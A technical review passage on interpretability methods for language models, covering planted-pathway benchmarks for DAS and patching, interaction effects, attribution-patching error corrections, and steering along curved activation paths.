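Distance in later layers, like Leeper and Zha's modesty statistic, measures how unusual an intervention's consequences are. HPC does better on visible pathways because it also tests whether the answer depends on the unusual activity.

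This success follows partly from how the test is set up. A silent unit's natural range is zero, so clamping it is almost the same as switching the pathway off, which is how Liu and Chen define the correct label. They therefore treat the visible families as a sanity check. The scores are also averages over configurations. When they pooled all of GPT-2's successes on the pronoun task, HPC scored only 0.68 to 0.77 for visible pathways. Scores for single configurations are evidently unstable, since rerunning one on a different graphics card lowered its HPC score from 0.86 to 0.76 and its number of wrong-mechanism successes from 246 to 66.

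In-range pathways are the harder test. Suppose two neurons each vary between 0 and 1 and are always equal on natural inputs. An intervention that sets one to 1 and the other to 0 leaves both within their ranges, so clamping doesn't change them. Projecting the pair onto the line where they are equal changes both values to 0.5. HPC with local projection makes a similar correction in many dimensions, using the 30 nearest natural activations with the same answer. It raised the in-range scores to between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on verb agreement in Qwen2.5-7B, but on pronouns it reached only 0.57 in GPT-2 and 0.48 in Qwen2.5-7B. Liu and Chen regard in-range pathways as an open problem.

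### What DAS finds when a shortcut exists

DAS learns its direction by trial and error, so it can learn to use a planted pathway. Liu and Chen trained it on the modified models in two ways. Ordinary DAS could choose any direction, while restricted DAS could not use the 32 directions in which the activations vary most or the direction that DAS had found in the unmodified model. If the real signal lies in the excluded directions, any success by restricted DAS must come from something other than that signal. The figures below are for visible pathways.

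| Model | Ordinary DAS: pathway-dominated share of successes, pronouns | Same, verbs | Restricted DAS: success rate on pronouns | Same, with no planted pathway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% | 12–26% | 1.3% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% | 16–20% | 0.8% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% | 15–18% | 1.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% | 8–10% | 0.1% |

On the pronoun task, 81–100% of ordinary DAS's successes were pathway-dominated. GPT-2 has a strong natural signal for verb agreement, and DAS mostly used it on that task. The last two columns show that restricted DAS almost never changed a pronoun until there was a shortcut to find. This reproduces the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described, in models where the correct diagnosis is known.

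These percentages depend on the strength of the pathways, which Liu and Chen fixed in advance and did not vary. DAS relied on in-range pathways much less. On pronouns, these pathways dominated between 6% and 25% of its successes.

Penalising unnatural activity during training can make DAS rely less on a hidden pathway. In GPT-2, Liu and Chen added a term to the DAS objective that grows as later MLP activations move away from natural ones with the intended answer. On the pronoun task, the penalty lowered the success rate of DAS from 94–98% to 87–89%, and the share of successes dominated by the pathway from nearly all to under 5%. DAS then changed the pronoun mostly through the model's own mechanism.

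The penalty was much less effective for restricted DAS, which had no natural mechanism to use instead. It reduced the success rate from 66% to 17% with hijack pathways, but only from 34.5% to 30% with distributed ones. At least 92% of the remaining successes with visible pathways were still pathway-dominated. A researcher who has ruled out the most obvious directions therefore can't rely on this penalty to make a new finding trustworthy.

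Grant and colleagues had tried a penalty that, at the point of intervention, pulls the altered activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended variable values. In a synthetic task with ten classes, training on this penalty alone cut a measure of the gap between altered and natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, without reducing accuracy. The learned directions also worked better on classes left out of training. Grant and colleagues warn that bringing activations closer to natural ones doesn't rule out a hidden pathway, and the poor scores for distance on the planted benchmark support that warning. Liu and Chen did not test this penalty on their benchmark.

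### Checking unmodified models

Planted pathways can show that a detector misses something, or that DAS will use a shortcut if one exists, but not how often training produces such shortcuts by itself. To look for natural shortcuts, Liu and Chen ran HPC on the original models and counted successful interventions with a score above 1. They added a third task, the one in which the model must name the person who receives a drink.

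For full patches, difference-of-means steering and ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes scored above 1 in any model and task, and none did in Qwen2.5-7B. For restricted DAS, few if any successes scored above 1 in most settings. When the researchers excluded only the most variable direction and the direction ordinary DAS had found, restricted DAS succeeded 2,232 times in Pythia-6.9B, and none of these successes scored above 1. This is probably because the genuine signal extends beyond the excluded directions, as Wu and colleagues had argued in their reply to Makelov and colleagues.

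Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With the same exclusion, 49 of restricted DAS's 154 successes on verb agreement (32%) scored above 1, as did 10 of 71 on pronouns. Excluding four directions instead of one gave similar figures. All the suspect cases came from interventions at the last token in layer 20 that pushed normally active neurons beyond their usual range. Restricted DAS succeeded on only about 6% of the verb examples in this setting, so the suspect cases make up only about 2% of its attempts.

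Liu and Chen call these cases candidates. Later layers can react to the clamping itself, which may make an answer seem to depend more on unusual activity than it does. Nobody knows the correct label here, either.

To find out what this check could have missed, they applied the same cut-off to interventions that had succeeded through the wrong mechanism in the models with planted pathways. It caught 80–94% of those that used visible pathways, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range ones. The low figures for unmodified models are therefore good evidence that standard interventions on these tasks seldom depend on neurons far outside their natural range, but almost no evidence about whether they depend on unnatural combinations of individually normal values.

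HPC also clamps only MLP neurons at the last token, so it can miss pathways that work through attention. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found such effects in six small unmodified models. At each place they tested, they compared DAS with a patch of the entire activation. The full patch involves no training, so its effect shows how much the model itself passes on through that place. At 4,300 of the 18,221 places, DAS moved the answer even though the full patch had no detectable positive effect, either alone or together with a patch elsewhere in the same layer. Holding later attention patterns fixed removed 75% of DAS's total effect at these 4,300 places.

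Most of these effects were small. The median was 4% of the effect of replacing the whole input, and nine in ten were below 43%. Many would not change the model's answer, so Liu and Chen would not have counted them as successes. They still matter to researchers mapping where a model stores information, because a map made with DAS would mark places that contribute almost nothing on natural inputs.

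### Models built around a known circuit

Other benchmarks start from a correct mechanism instead of adding a wrong one. The tool Tracr compiles a short program into a transformer, so the transformer's circuit is known exactly. But most of the resulting weights are zero, unlike in trained models. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) trained 86 small transformers to follow known circuits while keeping the weights more realistic.

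Gupta and colleagues' method first assigns each step of a program to particular attention heads or MLPs. During training, it swaps the value of a step between two inputs in the program, makes the corresponding swap in the network, and penalises any difference between the program's output and the network's. With this penalty alone, unassigned components can still do part of the computation, so the method also swaps their activations and penalises any change in the output. Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until they gave the right answer every time on validation data under both kinds of swap.

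Even these circuits are correct only for some interventions. When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with averages, only components in the circuit mattered, but when they used zeros, components outside it mattered too. The training method permits this. Suppose a component outside the circuit outputs 2 on every input and later layers rely on that constant. Swapping its value between inputs or replacing it with its average changes nothing, but setting it to zero does. In Hurwicz's sense, the circuit is structural for swaps and averages but not for zeros.

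In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice can distort the search for circuits. Researchers usually judge a proposed circuit by its faithfulness, which is how closely the model's output matches the original when they replace everything outside the circuit. The team altered known circuits without changing their size, then checked whether faithfulness was higher for the version that matched the model's own answers more often on new prompts.

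On one InterpBench task, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered ones. The worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 1.1% of comparisons when activations were replaced with ones from other prompts, and in 71.7% when they were replaced with zeros. With zeros, the circuit that scored higher matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average. On a GPT-2 task that involves comparing years, switching to zeros raised the error rate among altered circuits from 4.4% to 53.4%. Geng and colleagues also restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases where the worse circuit had scored higher, which reversed the ranking in 96 of them. However, they judged which circuit was better using activations from other prompts, so their comparison favours that kind of replacement over zeros.

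A benchmark that uses ordinary trained models avoids artificial circuits but has no known correct circuit to check methods against. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe, 2025) compared methods on four tasks and five models. DAS located variables best, and sparse autoencoder features did no better than single neurons. A later competition based on *MIB* scored entries by whether intervening on a variable changed the model's behaviour as expected. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components improved substantially on earlier ones.

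A direction that works through a hidden pathway would also do well on such a score. Non-linear methods have a further problem, because Sutter and colleagues found that flexible maps can reach 100% even on untrained models. Better scores in the competition could therefore come from better localisation, hidden pathways or extra flexibility.

InterpBench could in principle separate these explanations, because the correct mechanism in each of its models is known. But the models are very small, each carries out only one algorithm, and DAS was not tested on them. Gupta and colleagues assigned variables to whole heads and MLPs, whereas DAS looks for directions within an activation. They suggest training models in which each variable has its own subspace, which would let researchers check a direction found by DAS against the correct one.

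## Measurements of patching in unmodified language models

Unmodified models have no planted pathways, so researchers can't label each intervention as genuine or misleading. They can still measure how far interventions move activations, how much the results depend on the setup, and whether an effect measured for one component holds when another component changes.

### How far interventions stray

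Grant and colleagues measured three common interventions. In the first, they added a difference of means to activations in Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in an experiment on how the model tracks which attribute belongs to which entity. In the second, they passed 2,000 activations from layer 25 of the same model through a sparse autoencoder and kept the reconstructions. In the third, they made DAS swaps in a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama.

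They compared altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, the smallest average distance that the points of one set must move to match the other set. If the natural activations lie at 0 and 1 and the altered ones at 0.5 and 1.5, the distance is 0.5. Two sets of natural activations also differ somewhat, so they computed a baseline by replacing each altered activation with the natural one it should have matched.

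All three interventions exceeded the baseline, even the autoencoder, although a reconstruction should leave the activation unchanged. Grant and colleagues point out that this doesn't make the methods invalid. The distance includes harmless changes, and because it is measured over a whole set of activations, it can't be used to identify which individual interventions are a problem.

### Training DAS to stay closer

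The penalty that Grant and colleagues tried in their synthetic task is a version of the counterfactual latent loss. Suppose a DAS swap should change a sentence's subject from singular to plural and leave its tense in the present. The target for the altered activation ĥ is then h_CL, the average of natural activations from sentences with a plural subject and present tense. The loss is

L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL)

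where cos is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. DAS minimises its usual loss plus εL_CL, where ε sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty does not edit ĥ directly. It changes which directions DAS learns to swap.

In the 7-billion-parameter model, small values of ε reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering the share of swaps that gave the predicted output. DAS could therefore find directions that worked equally well but disturbed the activations less, so part of the divergence was avoidable.

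Grant and colleagues also tested whether divergence predicts how well the learned directions transfer. They split the synthetic data into closely spaced and widely spaced classes and trained a separate small network on each group. They learned directions on one group and tested them on the other. Across 30 training runs, accuracy on the other group was about 3.4 percentage points lower for each 0.1 increase in earth mover's distance in training. The distance explained 73% of the variance in accuracy.

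The 30 runs came from three versions of the loss, two data groups and five random seeds. Some of the correlation may therefore reflect other differences between the losses. The fitted line's errors are also far from normally distributed, so a few runs could strongly influence the fit. Nobody has yet reported the same relationship in a language model.

### The choice of corruption

Most patching experiments do not learn a direction, but the researcher still has to choose the second prompt. Zhang and Nanda showed in 2023 that this choice can strongly affect the result. They gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the subject either with random noise or by swapping in another landmark, such as the Colosseum. They then restored the clean outputs of a window of five neighbouring MLPs at a time. With noise, the effect peaked clearly around layer 16, which fitted an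 earlier claim that the middle layers retrieve facts, but with a swap the peak was barely visible. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap.

Attention patterns in the task with two names, where the model must say who receives the drink, hint at the cause. In GPT-2 small, attention heads called Name Movers copy the correct name, and earlier S-Inhibition heads steer them away from the repeated name. On ordinary prompts, the Name Movers give the correct name 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the names, this pattern stayed the same with the roles reversed. When they added noise instead, the Name Movers gave the two names 26% and 21% of their attention. Restoring the S-Inhibition heads' clean values then recovered all of the logit difference after a swap, but only 49% of it after noise. The noise apparently disrupted the Name Movers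 as well as removing the information about the names.

Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps, though they don't claim that noise always exaggerates the peaks. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, swaps gave sharper peaks than noise did.

Patching results can also depend on which words differ between two natural prompts. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted only the second mention of the repeated name, patching found at most one of the three Name Movers. When they corrupted the first two names instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Patching can only trace information that differs between the two prompts, so a component that appears unimportant may be handling information the prompts share.

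### Breaking a component and restoring it

The direction of the patch matters too. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, compare inserting a corrupted activation into a clean run with restoring a clean activation in a corrupted run. Write Y(r, h) for the logit difference when the rest of the model runs on prompt r and one head has its output from prompt h. Let 1 stand for the clean prompt and 0 for the corrupted one. Then

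restoring effect = Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0)

breaking effect = Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0)

interaction = breaking effect − restoring effect

If the head and the rest of the model contribute separately to the output, the interaction is zero. Suppose instead that

Y = h + r + ½hr

where h and r are now numbers, both 0 on the corrupted prompt and d on the clean one. Restoring the head adds d, while breaking it removes d + ½d². When d is 1, the effects are 1 and 1.5. When d is 3, they are 3 and 7.5. The interaction becomes nine times as large when the distance triples.

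Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove a general version of this. If δ_M is the change in the head's output between the two prompts, and δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the head, then

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

where H̄ is the average curvature of the later computation, meaning its matrix of second derivatives. The interaction is therefore small when the prompts produce similar activations or the later layers respond almost linearly. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues gradually moved the patched outputs of six heads from their clean values towards their corrupted ones. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance, as the formula predicts when δ_B stays fixed and the curvature changes little.

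To see whether this affects conclusions, they ranked all of GPT-2 small's attention heads by each effect. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree exactly.

| Task | How the prompts differ | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | One noun, singular or plural | 0.996 |
| Two names | The names switch places | 0.919 |
| Two names | Three unrelated names replace the originals | 0.509 |

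The correlation on the last set-up was only 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. On a year-comparison task, it was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.10 in GPT-2 XL.

When the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names, restoring the Name Mover L9H9 raises the logit difference by 2.575, more than restoring any other head does. Breaking it lowers the difference by only 0.294, the twelfth-largest effect. Restoring the heads that detect a repeated name has almost no effect, because the corrupted prompt contains no repeated name, but breaking them in the clean run does matter.

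Using prompts closer to the original reduces interactions, but it can also make patching miss components. When the two names only switch places, ranking heads by the effect of breaking each one alone puts all four of the circuit's induction heads, which help to locate the repeated name, outside the top 26. When three unrelated names replace the originals, one of those heads ranks second. No single choice of prompts suits every claim, even when every prompt is natural.

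Vaidyanathan and colleagues also measured interactions in 129 programs compiled with Tracr, and in 99 of them the interaction was essentially zero everywhere. Tests on compiled models may therefore make patching look more reliable than it is in trained models.

Interactions also mean that effects measured separately may not add up to the combined effect. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments with noise, restoring three, five or ten neighbouring MLPs together produced peaks 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the separate effects. In GPT-2 small, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the published two-name circuit lowers the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowers it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowers the difference by 1.44 when the circuit is intact, but raises it by 1.08 when the circuit is already ablated, because those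 heads then shift the output towards the wrong name.

### States that single-site patching does not reach

Researchers often explain a circuit by patching its components one at a time. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) work out what researchers can miss this way. Suppose component A's output feeds into component B, the numbers a and b summarise their outputs, and normally b = ma + c. Let a₀ be the value of a in the clean run.

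If a researcher patches A, B recomputes by its usual rule. Every state reached in this way satisfies

b − ma − c = 0

If the researcher patches B instead, A keeps its clean value because it comes earlier in the network. Every state then satisfies

a − a₀ = 0

Single-site patching reaches only these two lines. Now multiply the two expressions:

g = (a − a₀)(b − ma − c)

One of the two factors is zero at every state on either line, so g is zero in every single-site experiment. If a function f(a, b) predicts all the results correctly, so does f + λg for any number λ. Any other polynomial that is zero on both lines must contain both factors, so g is the simplest interaction that these experiments cannot detect.

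For example, if a₀ = 0, m = 1 and c = 0, then g = a(b − a), and we can compare f = a + b with f + g.

| Experiment | a | b | f | f + g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch A to 2, B recomputes | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Patch B to 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Patch A to 2 and B to 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |

Only the joint patch distinguishes between the two hypotheses. A general cubic polynomial in a and b has 10 coefficients. Patching one site gives results along a line, which determine four independent combinations of those coefficients. The two lines share the clean state, so single-site patching determines seven combinations in total and leaves three (30%) undetermined. With five components, the polynomial has 56 coefficients and single-site patching determines 16 combinations, leaving 71.4% undetermined.

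These figures assume that B depends linearly on A. Kadu and colleagues prove that if the connection is an idealised normalisation step, only polynomials of degree five or higher can stay hidden. If it is a softmax, the function that attention heads use to turn scores into weights, no polynomial can stay completely hidden.

Real activations also scatter around any fitted line. Kadu and colleagues tested pairs of attention layers in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B in 185 runs across five tasks. In every run, single-site patching could in principle detect every cubic interaction, but some would barely show up. To measure this, they estimated g from the activations alone and compared its mean square under joint and single-site patching. The mean square was more than ten times as large under joint patching in 171 runs. In 180 runs, the ratio of the joint to the single-site mean square was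 also higher for g than for 95% of randomly chosen polynomials.

Kadu and colleagues chose this analysis after inspecting the data, and many runs share prompts. The ratios also describe how visible an interaction would be if the model had one, but they do not show that it has one.

Differences in patch range can distort such comparisons. Kadu and colleagues' single-site patches went beyond the second prompt's values by half the distance between the two prompts' activations, while their first set of joint patches did not go beyond those values. In 105 of the 185 runs, joint patching seemed worse than single-site patching at detecting at least one interaction. With matching ranges, this happened in only 9 runs. The wider range had made the single-site experiments look more informative than they were, because polynomials can become very large outside the normal range.

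### Whether an effect carries over

Finding out whether the model contains an interaction requires the missing runs. Kadu and colleagues carried them out in GPT-2 small, with an S-Inhibition head as A and a Name Mover as B. Write Y(u, v) for the logit difference when the experimenter sets their outputs to u and v, and let 0 now stand for each head's clean output. The test is

T = [Y(u, v) − Y(u, 0)] − [Y(0, v) − Y(0, 0)]

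The first bracket is the Name Mover's effect after a change to the S-Inhibition head. The second is the effect that single-site patching measures. If T is zero, the two effects are equal. In the run for Y(u, 0), the experimenter has to hold the Name Mover at its clean output, because the head would otherwise recompute its output.

They paired four S-Inhibition heads with three Name Movers on three prompts. After they excluded runs whose output varied too little, 31 runs remained, each with 256 combinations of u and v. In the median run, the typical size of T (its root mean square) was 0.007 logits, or 2.62% of the Name Mover's typical effect. The largest T in each run had a median of 17.4% of the typical effect.

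Kadu and colleagues then repeated the test on 24 new prompts from eight sentence templates, using criteria they had set in advance. In all eight templates, T stayed below both limits, 0.10 logits and 1% of the Name Mover's full range of effects. That range includes exaggerated patches and was about 6.5 times the typical effect in the first experiment, so the 1% limit is less strict than it seems. If the same ratio held for the new prompts, T was roughly 3% to 6% of the typical effect.

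They still call the result exploratory because one part of the planned test was inconclusive. That part was meant to compare these heads with four early heads that have no known role in the task, but most of the early heads' values of T were too close to rounding error to compare. The early heads are also several layers earlier in the model, so even a clear difference might have been due to depth rather than function.

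The test also leaves out the main function of the S-Inhibition heads, which is to change where the Name Movers attend and therefore what they write. Kadu and colleagues forced the Name Mover's output, so they tested only whether a given output has the same consequences after a change upstream.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues let later heads recompute and found much larger changes. They studied two Negative Name Movers, heads in the same circuit that push towards the wrong name. Ablating L10H7 on its own raises the logit difference by 1.25, but ablating it after the S-Inhibition head L8H6 has been ablated raises the difference by only 0.62. Kadu and colleagues tested different heads, but the two findings are compatible. A fixed output can have nearly the same effect in both contexts even though the head would no longer produce that output by itself. Predicting what happens after an upstream change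 requires knowing both how the head's output changes and what effect a given output has.

### Errors of linear approximation

Patching every component of a large model separately takes a great many runs. Researchers often use a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients. If a patch changes an activation by δ, and M is the output measure, the estimate is

estimated effect = ∇M · δ

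One backward pass through the network gives the gradient ∇M for every component at once. The estimate is exact if the output responds linearly to the patch. Otherwise the error is

½δᵀHδ + smaller terms

where H is the curvature of M with respect to the patched activation. The interaction formula of Vaidyanathan and colleagues also contains the curvature of the later layers, so both problems get worse as patches become larger.

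*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) shows that most of attribution patching's error comes from the network after the patched component. Some earlier corrections used the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function, but the curvature of the whole later computation was 2 to 66 times as large and almost unrelated to it (correlation 0.04).

Zhang and Wang therefore calculate ½δᵀHδ for the full network, which takes one more backward pass, and add it to the estimate. For large patches, they split the change into several steps and recalculate the gradient and curvature at each step. They tested 14 combinations of model and task. The table gives the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

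| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, two names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |

In Pythia-410M, the patches are so large that the one-step correction overshoots and more than doubles the error. On factual prompts, even five steps leave an error above 30% in every model. The theory predicts that the error shrinks quickly with more steps if the output changes smoothly, so five steps may be too few or the output may change too sharply.

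Such errors can remove a component from a circuit. In GPT-2, the head L4H11 helps detect the repeated name. Patching ranks it seventh in importance, but attribution patching underestimates its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranks it twenty-seventh. The one-step correction moves it to twelfth.

Zhang and Wang also propose a reliability score, the size of the correction divided by the size of the original estimate. For L4H11 it is 1.32, well above their suggested threshold of 0.3. In Pythia-410M, this threshold flagged 89% of the estimates that were wrong by more than half. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had errors that large.

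Zhang and Wang treat ordinary patching as the correct answer, so a perfect correction would reproduce any misleading effect of the patch. Gradients can miss a hidden pathway that patching would trigger. In the toy network y = b + ReLU(a − 2), raising a from 0 to 5 increases the output by 3. At a = 0, both the gradient and the curvature with respect to a are zero, so attribution patching and the one-step correction predict no change. With five steps, the correction predicts an increase of 2.

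## Steering experiments: strength, side effects and curved paths

Attribution patching makes its worst errors on large patches. Steering often changes activations even more, because researchers choose whatever strength produces the desired behaviour.

*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that a steering vector often needs to be about as long as the activation, or longer. Adding a vector of equal length at right angles turns the activation by 45 degrees. Researchers often also steer at many positions at once. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, adds the vector at layer 40 at every token position while the model writes its answer. Each token written under steering then becomes part of the input for the next. Small pushes can add up across positions, as Leeper and Zha's small but persistent policy shocks did over time.

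Steering at every position is equivalent to editing the model. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Steering Works* that if a layer computes Wh + b, adding a steering vector v, scaled by m, to its output is the same as changing the bias from b to b + mv. The steered model is therefore slightly different from the original, and its behavior may not reveal how the original works.

### Effect and damage at different strengths

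Xu and colleagues measured how the effect and the damage change with the strength m. For each prompt they used two prepared answers, one that expresses the target trait and one that expresses its opposite. If the prompt asks for a restaurant review and the trait is positivity, one answer praises the food and the other complains about it. Write P₊ and P₋ for the probabilities that the model gives these two answers. Then

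preference = log(P₊ / P₋)

utility = log[(P₊ + P₋) / (1 − P₊ − P₋)]

Suppose steering changes P₊ from 0.06 to 0.03 and P₋ from 0.02 to 0.001. Preference rises from 1.1 to 3.4, because the positive answer is now 30 times as likely as the negative one instead of 3 times. Utility falls from −2.4 to −3.4, because the model is now less likely to give either answer.

In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference rose almost linearly while the steering strength m was small, then flattened out. Utility peaked near m = 0, fell as steering got stronger in either direction, and eventually levelled off. Scaling up a fine-tuned change to the weights produced similarly shaped curves.

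These curves are measurements, but the utility score counts any answer other than the two prepared ones as a failure. If steering leads the model to write a different but good review, utility still falls.

The explanation for the curves rests on two assumptions. The first is that ordinary activations at each layer lie on or near a low-dimensional manifold. The second is that later layers process a steered activation less reliably the further it lies from that manifold, and that this causes most of the damage. Xu and colleagues represent the loss of reliability by a factor D(m), which for positive m is

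D(m) = [1 + (m − m₊)²/L₊]^(−p₊)

with separate constants for negative m. They then fit the curves

preference = (αm + β)D(m) + b

utility = β′D(m) + b′

where each curve has its own version of D. The fits are close, with R² above 0.95 in most settings. But no measured distance from natural activations enters the formulas. The researchers chose the constants to match the outputs, and the preference formula has nine of them, so it could fit many smooth curves that bend and flatten.

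A simpler calculation gives similar shapes without a manifold. Most language models rescale the residual stream to a standard length before passing it to each component. If h and v both have length 1 and are at right angles, rescaling h + mv leaves the following amounts of h and v.

| Strength m | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering direction, m/√(1 + m²) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
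| Original activation, 1/√(1 + m²) | 1 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.20 |

The steering direction grows almost linearly and then flattens, as preference does. The original activation is strongest at m = 0 and then fades, as utility does. Real models are more complicated, and strongly steered activations probably leave the natural region. But the curves alone can't establish that leaving it causes the damage, since diluting the original activation might be enough.

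The choice of vector matters as well as its strength. On a multiple-choice test of psychopathic tendencies, a difference-of-means vector raised Gemma's rate of trait-matching answers from 50% to only 53%. A vector that Xu and colleagues trained to raise preference while preserving utility raised it to 99%.

### Moving steered activations back towards natural ones

If leaving the natural region does cause damage, moving a steered activation back should reduce it. Luo and colleagues do this with a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They trained it on one billion residual-stream activations from ordinary web text. In training, they mix a natural activation z₀ with random noise ε:

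z_t = (1 − t)z₀ + tε

The network receives z_t and t and learns to predict ε − z₀, the direction from the activation to the noise. Following that direction backwards in small steps turns noise into something resembling a natural activation. To correct a steered activation, they:

1. Add the steering vector as usual.
2. Standardise each coordinate, using its mean and standard deviation over natural activations.
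3. Mix the result with an equal share of noise (t = 0.5).
4. Remove the noise in 20 steps.
5. Undo the standardisation and let the rest of the language model run.

In the earlier example, two coordinates had standard deviation 1 and a correlation of 0.95, and swapping one coordinate produced the point (−1.5, 1.5), at a Mahalanobis distance of 9.5. If the distribution is Gaussian and the denoiser is perfectly trained, the correction keeps on average 81% of any displacement along the diagonal on which both coordinates rise together, but only 22% of a displacement across it. The point therefore moves to about (−0.33, 0.33) on average, with some random variation, and this average position is at a Mahalanobis distance of 2.1.

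The swap was meant to set the first coordinate to −1.5, so the correction also undid most of the intended change. The method should therefore work best for concepts that lie along directions in which natural activations vary a lot.

To check the diffusion model, Luo and colleagues generated activations from pure noise and compared them with natural ones using the Fréchet distance, which measures differences in mean and covariance.

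| Activations compared with natural ones | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Another natural sample | 0.22 | 2.60 |
| Largest diffusion model trained | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |

The imitation is good for the smaller model. For the larger model, it is only modestly better than the autoencoder's, although the autoencoder had the advantage of starting from real activations.

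In tests of sentiment, autoencoder features and personas, the correction made steered text express the concept more strongly at the same fluency. In one sentiment example, the 8-billion-parameter model continued the prompt "Also last year, the government announced plans". With ordinary steering at 1.2 times the typical activation length, it wrote "to build a new 1," followed by a long run of zeros. With the correction and steering at 1.6 times the typical length, it described a plan for "a new 1,000km long railway line". The correction helped most when the steering vector was longer than a typical activation, and diffusion models trained with more computing power did better.

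The correction did not remove all the damage. When the researchers steered a model towards an "evil" persona, the correction let them raise the steering strength from 2 to 3 at the same fluency score, but that score was only 34 out of 100.

The diffusion model also handles each token separately, without the rest of the prompt, so a corrected activation may resemble one that occurs in some web text but would never occur in this prompt. Liu and Chen found that interventions close to natural activations can still work through a hidden pathway, so fluent output doesn't show that the steered model reached its answer in the normal way.

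### Steering along a curve

A straight line between two natural activations can pass outside the region where natural activations lie. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues therefore steer along a curve fitted to natural activations.

Their main example uses questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" They recorded activations in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, reduced them to 64 dimensions, and averaged all those with the same correct answer. The seven averages form a loop, with the days in order. The researchers fitted a smooth closed curve s(u) through them, where u is the position along the curve. To steer from activation h₀ to activation h₁, at positions u₀ and u₁, the two methods use

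straight path: (1 − t)h₀ + th₁

curved path: s((1 − t)u₀ + tu₁)

As t goes from 0 to 1, they replace the model's activation with points along the path and record the probability of each day.

Suppose the loop were a perfect circle of radius 1. The midpoint of the curved path from Monday to Thursday lies between Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.45 from each and 2 from Saturday. The midpoint of the straight path lies near the centre of the circle, 0.81 from Tuesday and Wednesday, 0.97 from Monday and Thursday, and 1.22 from Saturday. No day stands out there, and no natural question produces such an activation.

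In the real model, probability moved along the curved path from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. On the straight path, it jumped between non-adjacent days, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. In some of their tasks, near the middle of the straight path, the combined probability of tokens unrelated to the question was higher than that of any single correct type of answer.

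To measure this, they fitted another curve through the model's natural output distributions and added up the steered outputs' distances from it. The distance between two distributions p and q is −log Σ√(pᵢqᵢ), which is zero when they are identical.

| Task | Curved path | Straight path |
|---|---|---|
| Days of the week | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

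Straight paths strayed 2.8 times as far as curved ones on average. Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the test in reverse, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in their natural order. For days of the week, the path they found matched the fitted curve with an R² of 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. The search targeted only the outputs, so this is useful evidence that the curve matters to later layers.

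However, both paths end at the same activation. Someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" gains little from the curve, which mainly improves the states in between. Those states matter when the target itself is intermediate. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of random numbers, from which it learned to predict numbers with the right mean and spread. They then steered it halfway from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The straight path reached a mean of 500, but the predictions were far more spread out than the intended standard deviation of 100, a side effect that checking only the mean would have missed. The curved path stayed much closer to the target.

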